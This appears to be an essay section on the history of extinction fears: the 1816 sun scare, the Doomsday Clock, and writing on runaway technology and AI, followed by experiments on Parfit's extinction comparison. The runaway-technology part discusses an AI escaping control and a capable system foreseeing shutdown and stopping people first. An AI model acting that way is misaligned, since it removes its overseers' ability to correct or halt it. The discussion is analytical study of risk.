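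Torres and Moynihan disagree partly about what counts as extinction. Torres counts the death of all humans even if nature later brings them back, while Moynihan looks for a loss that nothing can reverse. Moynihan also stresses that a mistaken theory of nature held the idea back until Enlightenment science overturned it, whereas Torres stresses religious faith. D'Holbach fits either account, because he was both a student of the new science and a notorious atheist. A few unbelievers could entertain the idea in the 1770s while nearly everyone around them still ruled it out, so the dates conflict less than they seem to.

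Both historians rely mainly on philosophers, scientists and novelists, and their chronologies contain little about the public. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, a critical review of *X-Risk*, went further and presented the fear of extinction as an elite paranoia with a dark history. An early sign of wider interest appeared in Paris in 1773, when the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the chance that a comet would hit the Earth. Rumours that he had predicted a collision alarmed the city, though frightened Parisians may have been thinking of God's judgment rather than extinction.

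### The sun scare of 1816

The summer of 1816 is much better documented. The Indonesian volcano Tambora had erupted the year before, and its dust brought cold and rain to Europe and North America. People could also see large spots on the sun. Someone in Bologna whom the newspapers called an astronomer had predicted that the world would end on 18 July. *The Times* of London wrote in June of a great fire, but most people who repeated the story expected the sun to go out.

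Some of the evidence concerns ordinary people. John Quincy Adams, then the American minister in London, wrote in his diary on 19 July that churches and chapels had been unusually crowded. A London servant named Eleanor Saunders was so frightened that she killed herself. The Science Museum's *The Year Without Summer* describes riots, Austrian troops controlling anxious crowds, and French government pamphlets explaining that sunspots were harmless.

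Vincent (2016), in *On This Day in 1816*, quotes the *Gazette de Lausanne* of 19 July, which reported that everybody was talking about the sunspots and the weather and that fear of the sun's extinction was almost universal. The article also promoted the astronomer Charles Rouy's evening demonstrations about sunspots, which was a reason to exaggerate the alarm. But the *Gazette* put the end of the world on its front page, while it always put reports of real hardship, such as farmers killing cattle for lack of feed, at the back.

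Other newspapers treated the panic as a joke. EarthSky quotes a report from the *London Chronicle* about "ridiculous apprehensions and absurd predictions", and a Virginia newspaper imagined a miser looking forward to cheap property once the sun went out. Americans had read about the prophecy and seen snow in June, but no prediction of the end of the world seems to have been widely believed in the United States that year. Bad weather and newspaper coverage were evidently not enough to cause a panic.

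It's also unclear how many of the frightened Europeans feared extinction. In Ghent, a cavalry regiment sounded its bugles during a thunderstorm on 11 July, and people ran into the street believing they had heard the seventh trumpet from the Book of Revelation. The prophecy gave a physical cause for the end of the world, but the people in Ghent still expected the Last Judgment.

Lord Byron, who spent the summer of 1816 near Geneva, wrote about extinction in his poem "Darkness". It begins "I had a dream, which was not all a dream" (quoted in BBVA OpenMind's *1816, the Year Without a Summer*, 2016). The sun goes out, people burn their homes for light, and famine kills nearly everyone. No god appears, and nobody learns anything from the disaster. The last two survivors are enemies who die of horror when they see each other.

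Byron's poem is weaker evidence about the public than its fame suggests. Patrick Vincent notes that nobody knows exactly when Byron wrote it. A painter later claimed that Byron was inspired by a day so dark that the chickens went to roost at noon, but Vincent found no other record of such a day. Geneva's weather tables show 16°C and cloud on 18 July and 20°C the next day. Vincent thinks the hunger and cold around Byron may have mattered more to the poem than the prophecy did.

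### The last man

Mary Shelley stayed near Byron that summer and began *Frankenstein* there. In *The Last Man* (1826), she described a plague that kills everyone except her narrator by the end of the twenty-first century. Moynihan calls this the first proper depiction of an existential catastrophe in which the rest of nature survives humanity. Because animals and plants flourish without us, the book is a story of human extinction rather than the end of the world.

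The last man was a fashionable theme among writers. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville had published a novel about him in 1805, and Thomas Campbell and Thomas Hood both published poems called "The Last Man" in the 1820s. Readers seem to have been less keen. Critics reviewed Mary Shelley's plague novel, *The Last Man*, harshly, and it remained little known until scholars took it up again in the 1960s. Her *Frankenstein*, about a creature that escapes its maker's control, was a success on the London stage by 1823. The two books differ in many ways besides their subjects, so the contrast can't show that audiences preferred runaway creations to plagues.

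Interest in extinction grew unevenly after that. According to Moynihan, early evolutionary theory encouraged confidence that humans would adapt and improve, and after 1859 writers worried more about degeneration, in which people survived in a worse form, than about extinction. Physicists predicted the heat death of the universe in the 1860s, but it was too distant to seem urgent.

Some writers were already imagining that humans would cause their own extinction, decades before anyone had the means to do it. In 1844 the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky wrote of an overcrowded humanity that exhausts its resources and blows itself up, and in the 1860s Samuel Butler warned that machines might displace people. The First World War prompted Winston Churchill and others to consider whether humanity could destroy itself.

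### The atomic scientists' campaign

The makers of the atomic bomb were the first people to face the danger of a runaway nuclear reaction. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill all life on Earth. The project was secret, so the public had no chance to take an interest. Work went ahead, and most people learned of the bomb only after the United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

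Several of the scientists then tried to frighten the public on purpose. In October 1945 Eugene Rabinowitch and John Simpson argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a moral duty to warn people about nuclear weapons, according to the Nuclear Museum. That December they and their colleagues in Chicago published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained* quotes Simpson as saying that, for the first time in modern history, scientists were making judgments about the use of their own inventions.

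Millions of people saw *Life*, but an article in it does not show that they wanted to read about the end of civilisation. Sales are better evidence of what people chose to read. *One World or None*, a 1946 collection of essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists, sold about 100,000 copies. When *The New Yorker* gave a whole issue to John Hersey's report on Hiroshima that August, newsstands sold out within hours. Hersey wrote about six survivors of one bomb, so his success shows an interest in nuclear war and its victims, not in extinction. It also fits Slovic's work on psychic numbing, because readers had individuals to care about.

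In the late 1940s and early 1950s, even scientists seldom claimed that a nuclear war would kill everyone. *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, records that the magazine wrote "We do not advise Americans that doomsday is near" after the first Soviet test in 1949. In 1953, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both testing hydrogen bombs, the magazine warned of "midnight for Western civilization". By then people were already talking about nuclear weapons ending the human species, because the physicist Leo Szilard had suggested in 1950 that a bomb containing cobalt could do it.

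### The Doomsday Clock

The campaign's best-known product, the Doomsday Clock, began as a magazine cover. In 1947 the editors wanted more readers and hoped to make their magazine look like popular ones such as *Life*, but they had little money. They turned to the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to one of the physicists. She drew a clock at seven minutes to midnight because, she said, "it suited my eye".

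Rabinowitch, the editor, decided when to move the clock's hand until he died in 1973. He relied on conversations with experts, according to The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*. The magazine's Science and Security Board has since taken over and reviews the setting every year in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The members discuss events and reach a judgment, without a formula for converting warheads or degrees of warming into seconds.

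| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason for the setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | The artist liked how it looked |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | Hydrogen bombs |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and cuts to nuclear arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea's nuclear test, and climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear war, climate change and information warfare |
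| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Aggressive great powers and collapsing agreements |

According to Lifehacker's *How the Doomsday Clock Works* (2018), the board that sets the clock first looked beyond nuclear weapons in 2007, when it added climate change. The board has since added biological threats and AI, but it still considers only dangers that people create, so it would not count a large asteroid on course for Earth.

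The Doomsday Clock's current setting, 85 seconds to midnight, is the closest so far. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) attributes this mainly to the breakdown of cooperation among the major powers. On AI, the statement discusses military use, pathogen design and the spread of false information, but not systems that escape human control. The closest thing it describes to a runaway technology is "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might multiply through every ecosystem because normal checks on growth wouldn't stop them. The next announcement is expected in January, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

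Critics object that the Clock measures nothing. Walt (2023), in *The ‘Doomsday Clock’ just moved 90 seconds to midnight*, quotes Lawrence Krauss, who from 2009 to 2018 led the group that sets the Clock, calling it unscientific and "a publicity stunt—and a successful one". *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a Scientific American column written when the hand stood at three minutes to midnight, pointed out that the board had left itself little room and asked whether it would soon be moving the hand in seconds. It has done so since 2020. The Clock's history also supports the critics. In October 1962, when the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the superpowers close to war, the hand stood at seven minutes to midnight, and its next move was away from midnight.

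The *Bulletin* replies that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool", in an FAQ that TRANSCEND has republished. That is a fair defence against the charge of bad science, but it leaves the Clock with no use except to attract attention, and nobody has shown clearly how much it attracts. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), Rachel Bronson, then the organisation's president, described letters from people who complained that the Clock scared children and from others who were grateful for it. The *Bulletin* reports that half of its readers are under 35, but that doesn't show how many readers it has. After the Clock's latest move, 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026) began with doubts about whether anybody still needed the reminder.

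### Does every age think its end is near?

People often answer warnings of catastrophe by saying that every generation has thought it was the last. If this means that some people in most periods have predicted the end, the historical record supports it well. In 1816 alone, others besides the Bologna astronomer predicted catastrophe. A priest in Naples announced that fire would rain on his city for four hours on 27 June and that serpents would eat the survivors, and a sect in Switzerland awaited the return of Christ.

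There is little good evidence that most people in every period have expected the world to end soon. No polls exist for most of history, and newspapers were more likely to report a suicide over a prophecy than the many people who ignored it. The available evidence suggests that expectations rise and fall. Americans mostly ignored a prophecy that the world would end in 1816, many Victorians expected steady improvement, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock back to 17 minutes to midnight in 1991.

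The failed predictions give us a reason to distrust people who name a date. They are less useful for judging whether extinction is possible. Any civilisation that looks back over its history will find only failed predictions of its own extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

Like present-day warnings, panics before 1945 involved a sign that everyone could see, newspapers that repeated the story, and readers who laughed at it. But experts have gone from calming the public to warning it. In 1816 Rouy lectured to convince Parisians that they had nothing to worry about. After 1945 physicists used the press to persuade Americans to worry more, and they spoke with authority because they had built the atomic bomb they feared.

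Once the danger came from people, the public could also do something about it. The Clock's keepers, first Rabinowitch and later the board, have moved the hand back eight times, usually after governments signed treaties or cut their arsenals. No treaty could have delayed the death of the sun that the Bologna astronomer predicted. A column in the New Statesman (2023) argued that hope mobilises people at least as well as fear, and that only secular language separates the *Bulletin* from a doomsday cult. The cult comparison doesn't account for the times the Clock was moved back.

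The *Bulletin* says its work rests on the belief that because humans created these dangers, "we can control them". That is easier to believe about a nuclear weapon, which stays in its silo until somebody launches it, than about mirror bacteria, which would keep multiplying even after their makers wanted them to stop.

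## Whether runaway technology is a separate kind of danger

A technology that carries on without its makers may be a separate kind of danger, or it may differ only slightly from other dangers that nobody fully controls. Polls can't settle this, because even if people worry more about AI than about asteroids, any of the many differences between the two could be the reason.

Writers have warned of machines out of control since at least 1863. Some feared that people would come to depend on machines too heavily to give them up, while others feared a machine that acts too fast, or spreads too far, for anyone to stop it.

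### Machines that people cannot give up

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, applied the theory of evolution to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch. He argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, and that this shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. The pocket watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Machines were also gaining the power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to do for them what intellect had done for humans.

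Butler didn't predict extinction. He expected machines to look after people as people look after horses and dogs, because machines would still need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He thought humans would probably be better off that way, though they would no longer run their own affairs.

The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. Butler added that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. He was at least half joking, since he also imagined a fertile union between two steam engines. But he moved too quickly from our inability to get rid of machines to our servitude, because nobody could abolish farming either, and few people would conclude that wheat governs them.

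More than a century later, the political scientist Langdon Winner treated the idea soberly in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). In a passage that The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes, he asked what governs instead of the usual question of who governs. He meant that a technological society may have requirements that shape its decisions no matter who holds office.

Winner described two ways this happens. Under the "technological imperative", existing technology forces further decisions on people. An encyclopedia entry, *Autonomous Technology*, gives the example of nuclear power stations, which oblige a country to store nuclear waste. In "reverse adaptation", people adjust their goals to fit the means they already have, as Mars Hill Audio explains in its introduction to an extract from Winner's book. For example, a space agency with spare rockets might look for missions to justify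 them.

Winner drew on the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who wrote that technology reduces a human being to "a slug inserted into a slot machine" (quoted by Aberystwyth University). But Winner criticised Ellul for ignoring human agency. He thought people had let technology get out of hand.

Winner's account doesn't require a technology to act by itself. If a country loses control whenever its past choices narrow its present ones, then it has also lost control of its roads and its pension system. Winner's argument describes well how people lose control of a technology, but we can't use it to distinguish an AI system from a coal-fired power station.

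### Machines that nobody can stop in time

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people dismissed Butler's fears because they wrongly believed a machine can only do what its maker has put into it. A checkers program had already shown otherwise. It compared the games it had won with those it had lost and changed the weight it gave to factors such as the value of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

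Wiener thought the danger came mainly from speed. People may have the power to stop a machine but learn too late that they should. He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't sense their body's position.

A fast machine does the most harm when it has the wrong purpose. Wiener recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses a magic charm to wish for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering £200 as consolation. Wiener's modern version was a machine that learns from war games when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules and destroy the country.

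None of this requires malice, or even a machine cleverer than people. But speed alone doesn't make a catastrophe. Wiener also described a bottle factory set to maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The war machine is worse because its action is irreversible, whereas someone can still switch the factory off.

Greater intelligence might also take away people's ability to switch a machine off. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), the computing pioneer Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Turing during the war, described how this could happen. In his early version (Good, 1962), people start with a machine as intelligent as a small lizard, improve it to the level of "the baby Newton", teach it how it works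 and ask it to design a better one.

In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

The definition guarantees that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much. Suppose, for illustration, that the first improvement adds one unit of intelligence and that every unit gained makes possible r further units:

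total gain = 1 + r + r² + r³ + …

If r is 0.5, the total approaches 2 and the gains shrink toward zero. If r is 1 or more, the gains continue until something else, such as a shortage of electricity, stops them. Good's argument requires r to be at least 1, but he didn't prove that it would be. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang has questioned this and other assumptions behind the intelligence explosion. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, dismisses self-improvement as a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. The idea's age doesn't count against it, but Good's timetable does look poor, since he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

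Good said that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good often leave out this condition. organism.earth's collection of his sayings, for example, ends the quotation before the condition. Without it, Good sounds more cheerful than he was. He began his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early, but in a 1998 biographical note he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would prevent anyone from stopping, and compared humanity to lemmings.

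Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried more about self-replication than about intelligence. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines differ from earlier weapons because they can copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but an object that copied itself every hour, and whose copies did the same, would become 16,777,216 objects in a day. The "grey goo" scare came from this idea. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas Joy expected that knowledge alone would soon let small groups cause mass destruction.

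The older fear of dependence appears in Joy's essay too. He quotes a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski in which people rely on machines for so many decisions that switching them off would amount to suicide. He also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined robot industries competing for energy and space until humans couldn't afford either and died out, even though nobody had attacked them.

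### Six dangers compared

The table compares six dangers on five features. "Begun" means the asteroid is on course to hit Earth, the infection is spreading, the first weapon has exploded, the climate is warming or the AI system has escaped control.

| Danger | Do humans cause it? | Does anyone intend harm? | Does the threat itself act? | Can people halt it once it has begun? | Does the same thing bring benefits? |
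|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | No | No | No, it only falls | Perhaps, with years of warning | Hardly any |
| Natural pandemic | No, though travel spreads it | No | It copies itself | Partly, with isolation and vaccines | No |
| Engineered pathogen | Yes | Yes in an attack, no in a leak | It copies itself | Partly, with isolation and vaccines | The virus rarely, the biology behind it often |
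| Nuclear war | Yes | Usually, but a false alarm could start it | No, people and their launch systems do | They can stop firing, but can't recall a missile | Power stations do, and some say deterrence does |
| Climate change | Yes | No | No, though warming can feed on itself | Slowly, by ending emissions | Yes, cheap energy |
| Uncontrolled AI | Yes | Usually not | Yes, it pursues a goal | Disputed | Yes, potentially very large ones |

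The hardest judgments are in the column on whether the threat acts. An asteroid follows its path and can't swerve to avoid a spacecraft sent to deflect it. A virus makes copies of itself, and although it can't plan a way around a vaccine, variants that happen to evade the vaccine will spread. An AI system might choose among plans, and a sufficiently capable one could foresee that people will try to switch it off and stop them before they try.

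An AI system can pursue a goal in this sense without being conscious, as Wiener's checkers program pursued a win. The relevant questions are whether a system picks its actions by their expected results and whether it can do so in the wider world as well as in a board game.

Intention is difficult for a related reason. The column covers people's intentions, and the makers of a runaway AI system would not want it to kill anyone. The system might still cause deaths on purpose, as a means to something else. *My cover story in Jacobin* quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. A terrorist who used an obedient AI system to design a weapon would be a different case, closer to an engineered pathogen. Quinnipiac's pollsters have asked Americans about both misuse and AI acting on its own.

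Runaway technology is hard to stop partly by definition, since nobody would call an AI system runaway if its makers could switch it off. It is more useful to ask how likely a technology is to get into that state. A nuclear war would also count as a case of runaway technology if governments had handed the decision to launch to a learning machine, as Wiener feared.

The benefits of a technology make people reluctant to stop developing it. Joy thought the problem was easier in 1945, because governments could separate military from commercial uses of nuclear technology reasonably well and detect the radioactivity from tests. When he wrote, companies were developing robotics and genetic engineering for profit, and the same work could lead to a cure or a plague.

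### The case for a separate class

In most stories of runaway AI, nobody chooses the outcome. In Elon Musk's example, a system assigned to pick strawberries redesigns itself to pick more and eventually turns the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. No farmer, programmer or enemy intended that. But nobody chose climate change either, so the lack of intent alone doesn't set runaway technology apart.

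The builders' behaviour is also strange. They warn that their work could be disastrous and carry on with it. Joy found a precedent in the atomic bomb project. Germany's surrender removed the original reason for the project, but when some physicists suggested stopping, Robert Oppenheimer argued for going on. According to Joy, a revised calculation put the chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, as Teller had feared, at three in a million, and Teller later said he had been able to rule it out entirely. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, three in a million would have meant nearly 7,000 expected deaths:

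0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900

The physicists who built the atomic bomb saw a danger in testing it and went ahead anyway, so AI developers are not unique in proceeding despite a danger they see. One difference is that the physicists could warn the public only afterwards, while AI researchers have issued public warnings in advance.

The best reason to treat runaway AI as a separate class of danger is that it pursues goals. Every other danger in the table either has no goal or depends on people who have one. People can study an asteroid or a virus without it learning from their plans, and they can bargain with a hostile government. They might be unable to do either with an out-of-control system that has its own aims. But this argument applies better to AI than to runaway technology in general. Mirror bacteria have no aims, and would be dangerous for the same reasons as a natural plague that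 nothing in nature kept in check.

### The case against

Arms races and carbon emissions also get out of control. Each government might prefer a world with fewer missiles or less carbon dioxide, but it fears being worse off if it acts alone. Joy himself called an arms race over the new technologies perhaps the greatest risk, because such races are very hard to end. Competition between countries was also why Good despaired in 1998. On this view, people lose control because they can't agree to stop, whatever they are building.

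That is largely right about the period before an AI system escapes. Governments would avoid the danger if they could agree to stop building it, and Joy pointed out that the United States had once given up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. After an escape, the danger differs from an arms race, which two governments can end by treaty at any stage because both consist of people who want to live. A treaty among humans would not bind the escaped machine.

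Scholars of technology raise another objection. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* notes that specialists mostly see technology as something society shapes, while Senator Bernie Sanders and almost every other influential American who discusses AI present it as fundamentally out of control. The specialists have a point against anyone who treats AI's arrival as a force of nature, but people can still lose control of a technology they have shaped. For example, a laboratory that chooses which virus to engineer has little control over it after a leak.

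The best-known argument against treating runaway technology as a separate kind of danger is that runaway machines already exist, in the form of companies. Kuipers (2012) described corporations as artificial creatures that act as intelligent agents in society, and thought the risk of robots taking over was very small. Chiang made the comparison famous in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He argued that technology startups behave like the AI people fear: they pursue a goal single-mindedly, ignore the damage and try to grow exponentially until no competitors remain. He thought the billionaires who feared superintelligent AI were probably sincere, but had unconsciously imagined a devil that behaved as they did.

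Chiang conceded that corporations don't operate autonomously. The people who run them can ask whether what they're doing is a good idea, but he argued that capitalism doesn't reward them for asking. He was far more worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a machine waking up.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies resemble the feared machines, since both would optimise for one thing and neglect the rest of what people value, but he denied that this shows the machines to be harmless or impossible. Stars resemble fusion power plants, and nobody concludes that fusion power will never work. He also distrusted the diagnosis that the fear is psychological projection. If a woman says that her husband hates their children, a therapist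 who decides that she is projecting her own feelings may later learn that he is abusing them.

The comparison between companies and superintelligent machines is also imperfect. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* observes that a company can design a better airliner than any one engineer, because many people can divide the work. But in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft would probably not have played the board game Go much better than its best employee. Companies think no faster than the people in them, can't copy their staff, and seldom improve their own ability to think. Their directors and employees would also object to any plan that would kill them. A superintelligent machine might have none of these limits.

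Alexander and Arbital are right that the analogy doesn't show the danger to be unreal. Chiang's essay is more useful for explaining why the fear attracts attention, whether or not it is justified. People may find runaway AI easy to imagine because they already deal with organisations that ignore them. Alexander objected that the idea of runaway AI began with philosophers and scientists rather than with technology billionaires. That refutes the narrow claim about Silicon Valley, but not the broader claim about people's experience of organisations. Wiener was neither a billionaire nor a Californian, but he still illustrated his argument with a factory that made too many bottles.

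In a later interview, excerpted in Downes's *Ted Chiang*, Chiang asked how much anyone would fear a new technology if the whole world were run like Denmark, with universal health care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people would fear it much less, because most worries about technology concern lost jobs and harder lives. If the same reasoning applies to extinction, Danes should worry less than Americans about AI killing everyone, and people who distrust large companies should worry more than people who trust them.

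### Features that might attract attention

Several of these features could make runaway technology stand out more, but a survey that only compares AI with asteroids can't show which ones do, because the two differ on nearly every feature. Researchers would have to vary one feature while keeping the number of deaths the same.

People may think extinction is worse, or worry about it more, when humans cause it. Experimenters have tested this by comparing human and natural causes. Even if it is true, it would draw more attention to nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, so it can't explain why a runaway machine would stand out from the other two.

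A threat that pursues a goal gives a story an opponent. This should most directly affect which stories people choose, so such a threat should sell more tickets and draw more clicks than a slow process such as global warming. To test this fairly, researchers could offer readers two stories with the same death toll, one about a machine that plans and one about a machine that breaks down. If readers chose both equally often, the goal would not be what attracts them.

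Believing that nobody can stop a threat may make people worry about it more, as Slovic's research on dread suggests. But it could also make the threat less of a priority, because voters have little reason to demand action they think would fail. The lack of a villain may also weaken interest, unless audiences see the companies that build the technology as villains.

People probably find a danger less frightening when they benefit from it. Joy thought so few people shared his alarm because they were in the habit of accepting new inventions immediately and without question. His friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This implies that people who use AI every day should fear it less than those who don't, though daily users also see more of what it can do.

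Warnings from people who build a technology should increase exposure, because reporters tend to find statements against commercial interest newsworthy. Their effect on concern is harder to predict. An audience may trust engineers because they know the technology best, or may conclude that engineers who truly expected it to kill everyone would stop working on it. An experiment could separate these reactions by attributing the same warning to an engineer who had resigned, one who had stayed, and an outside critic.

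## Experiments on how bad extinction seems and whether a human cause makes it worse

In some experiments on extinction, researchers change the number of deaths, or what participants read about the future, and ask how bad the outcome is. In experiments on smaller harms, such as dead seabirds and broken legs, the damage stays the same and the cause changes.

### Parfit's comparison as an experiment

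Derek Parfit thought that in human extinction the last 1% of deaths would be a greater loss than the first 99%, but he predicted that most people would think the opposite. Philosophers often cited this prediction, but nobody had tested it, the psychologist Stefan Schubert wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019).

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put the comparison to members of the public in Britain and the United States and to students at the University of Oxford. Together with a preliminary survey, the studies had about 2,500 participants. The basic version offered three outcomes:

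- A: No catastrophe happens.
- B: A catastrophe kills 80% of all people at once.
- C: The same catastrophe kills 100%.

Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who put A first and C last then judged whether the difference between A and B or the difference between B and C was greater "in terms of badness". Anyone who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

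The researchers changed Parfit's wording in three ways. They replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations of its own, with "no catastrophe". They left out the nuclear war because they saw no reason to specify one. They also lowered the death toll from 99% to 80% to make it more believable that humanity could recover.

Randomly chosen groups read four other versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it left people sterile but alive. In the third, people still died, and participants were asked to remember the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from B but would have no future after C. In the fourth, participants were told that unless humanity died out, it would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness.

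The table shows what share of the people who ranked A best and C worst found extinction uniquely bad. The last column covers people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The researchers recruited them through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and through related social media groups.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Committed to reducing existential risk |
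|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras die | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | – | – |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | – | – |
| People die, or humanity has a very good future | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

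As Parfit expected, most people saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying than between 80% and everyone dying. In the basic version, about three-quarters of the British participants and four-fifths of the Americans gave this answer. Psychic numbing would produce the same answer, because if people's feelings barely grow with the number of victims, the deaths of the last 20% add little.

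Schubert and colleagues suggest that people focus on the immediate deaths because they feel strongly for the victims, and that they also overlook the long term. The zebra and sterilisation versions test the first explanation, since both should arouse less feeling for individuals. The zebra results support it in both countries, but people may also be more used to thinking of animals as species that need saving, which would raise the figure for a different reason. Sterilisation had a clear effect only in Britain. The American difference, 29% against 19%, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

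The reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share in both countries. But some participants may have changed their answer because they also learned from the reminder that recovery was possible, which made B look better. The basic version leaves out what happens to the survivors of B, so a participant could easily picture them starving in the ruins.

The design also has a weakness. People who ranked the outcomes in some other order never saw the second question, and their number varied between versions. Among the Oxford students, 34 of 99 gave another ranking in the basic version, but only 15 of 97 did in the version with the very good future. The main result still holds if we count every British participant, including those who gave another ranking. In that case, 19% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 67% in the version with the very good future.

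Some of the published statistics for Britain also don't match the counts. The paper reports a chi-squared value (a measure of how far two shares differ beyond what chance would produce) of 30.30 for the comparison between those two versions, but the value calculated from the counts is about 120. The error understates the difference, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion.

### What a very good future implies about a bad one

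The largest change came from promising a wonderful future. A simple model shows why this could matter so much. Let D be the harm done if everyone now alive dies, and let F be the value of the future that the survivors of a smaller catastrophe could still have. If the harm is proportional to the number of deaths, and humanity recovers fully after losing 80%, then:

from no catastrophe to 80% dying: 0.8D

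from 80% dying to 100% dying: 0.2D + F

The step to extinction is larger only if F is more than 0.6D. With Parfit's original 99%, F would have to exceed 0.98D. Lowering the figure to 80% therefore made it easier to agree with Parfit, but most people still didn't agree with him.

Describing a very good future raises F, and describing a degraded one lowers it. If the survivors and their descendants would live for thousands of years under a tyranny nobody could remove, F might be close to zero, and extinction would add only the last fifth of the deaths. If their lives would be worse than no life at all, F would be negative, and some people might prefer that nobody survived. Such people weren't asked the second question, because they wouldn't have ranked extinction last.

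This is an extrapolation, because Schubert and colleagues compared a future they left undescribed with a very good one and did not include a terrible one. Their description of the very good future also included its great length, a guaranteed recovery after the 80% catastrophe, and a statement that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the future's quality from the effects of these other details.

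Their preliminary survey of 183 Americans provides some further support. The better participants expected the future to be, the worse they considered extinction (a correlation of 0.51). On average they expected a world about as good as the present one, which may be why so few people thought about losing a much better future until someone described it to them.

If people care about the quality of the future, a permanent tyranny should also seem like a terrible loss to them, because it would take away the good future. But they would have to think of that loss first, and the reminder experiment suggests that many people don't unless prompted.

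People may also value humanity's survival for its own sake. In Coleman, Caviola and colleagues' *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, participants preferred a long history with few people alive at once, such as a million at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter and more populous one. The researchers take this as evidence that people want humanity to continue, beyond any concern for people's welfare. This doesn't contradict the answers to Parfit's comparison, because asking how long humanity lasts prompts every participant to consider the long term.

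### Bad, uniquely bad and worth watching

In the preliminary survey, 78% of Americans said human extinction would be bad. Yet most people in the later samples didn't find it uniquely bad. They thought a catastrophe killing 80% of humanity would cause most of the harm that extinction would.

Neither judgment measures attention, because a person can sincerely call extinction the worst thing that could happen and never think about it again. Participants had agreed to take a survey, so they were asked about extinction whether or not it interested them. Judging how bad an event would be is also different from judging how likely or worrying it is.

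The experiments make it unlikely that most people are drawn to the subject of extinction because they see it as the loss of everything humanity might become, since most people don't weigh it that way until someone brings up the future. If the public turns out to prefer films about extinction to films about a few miserable survivors, there is probably another reason, such as the wish for an ending.

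Nearly all of the people committed to reducing existential risk, by contrast, found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may be a key motive for their work. But only 28 of them answered the second question in the basic version. Most had also probably come across the argument in the movement's own literature, so the judgment could be a result of their involvement rather than its cause.

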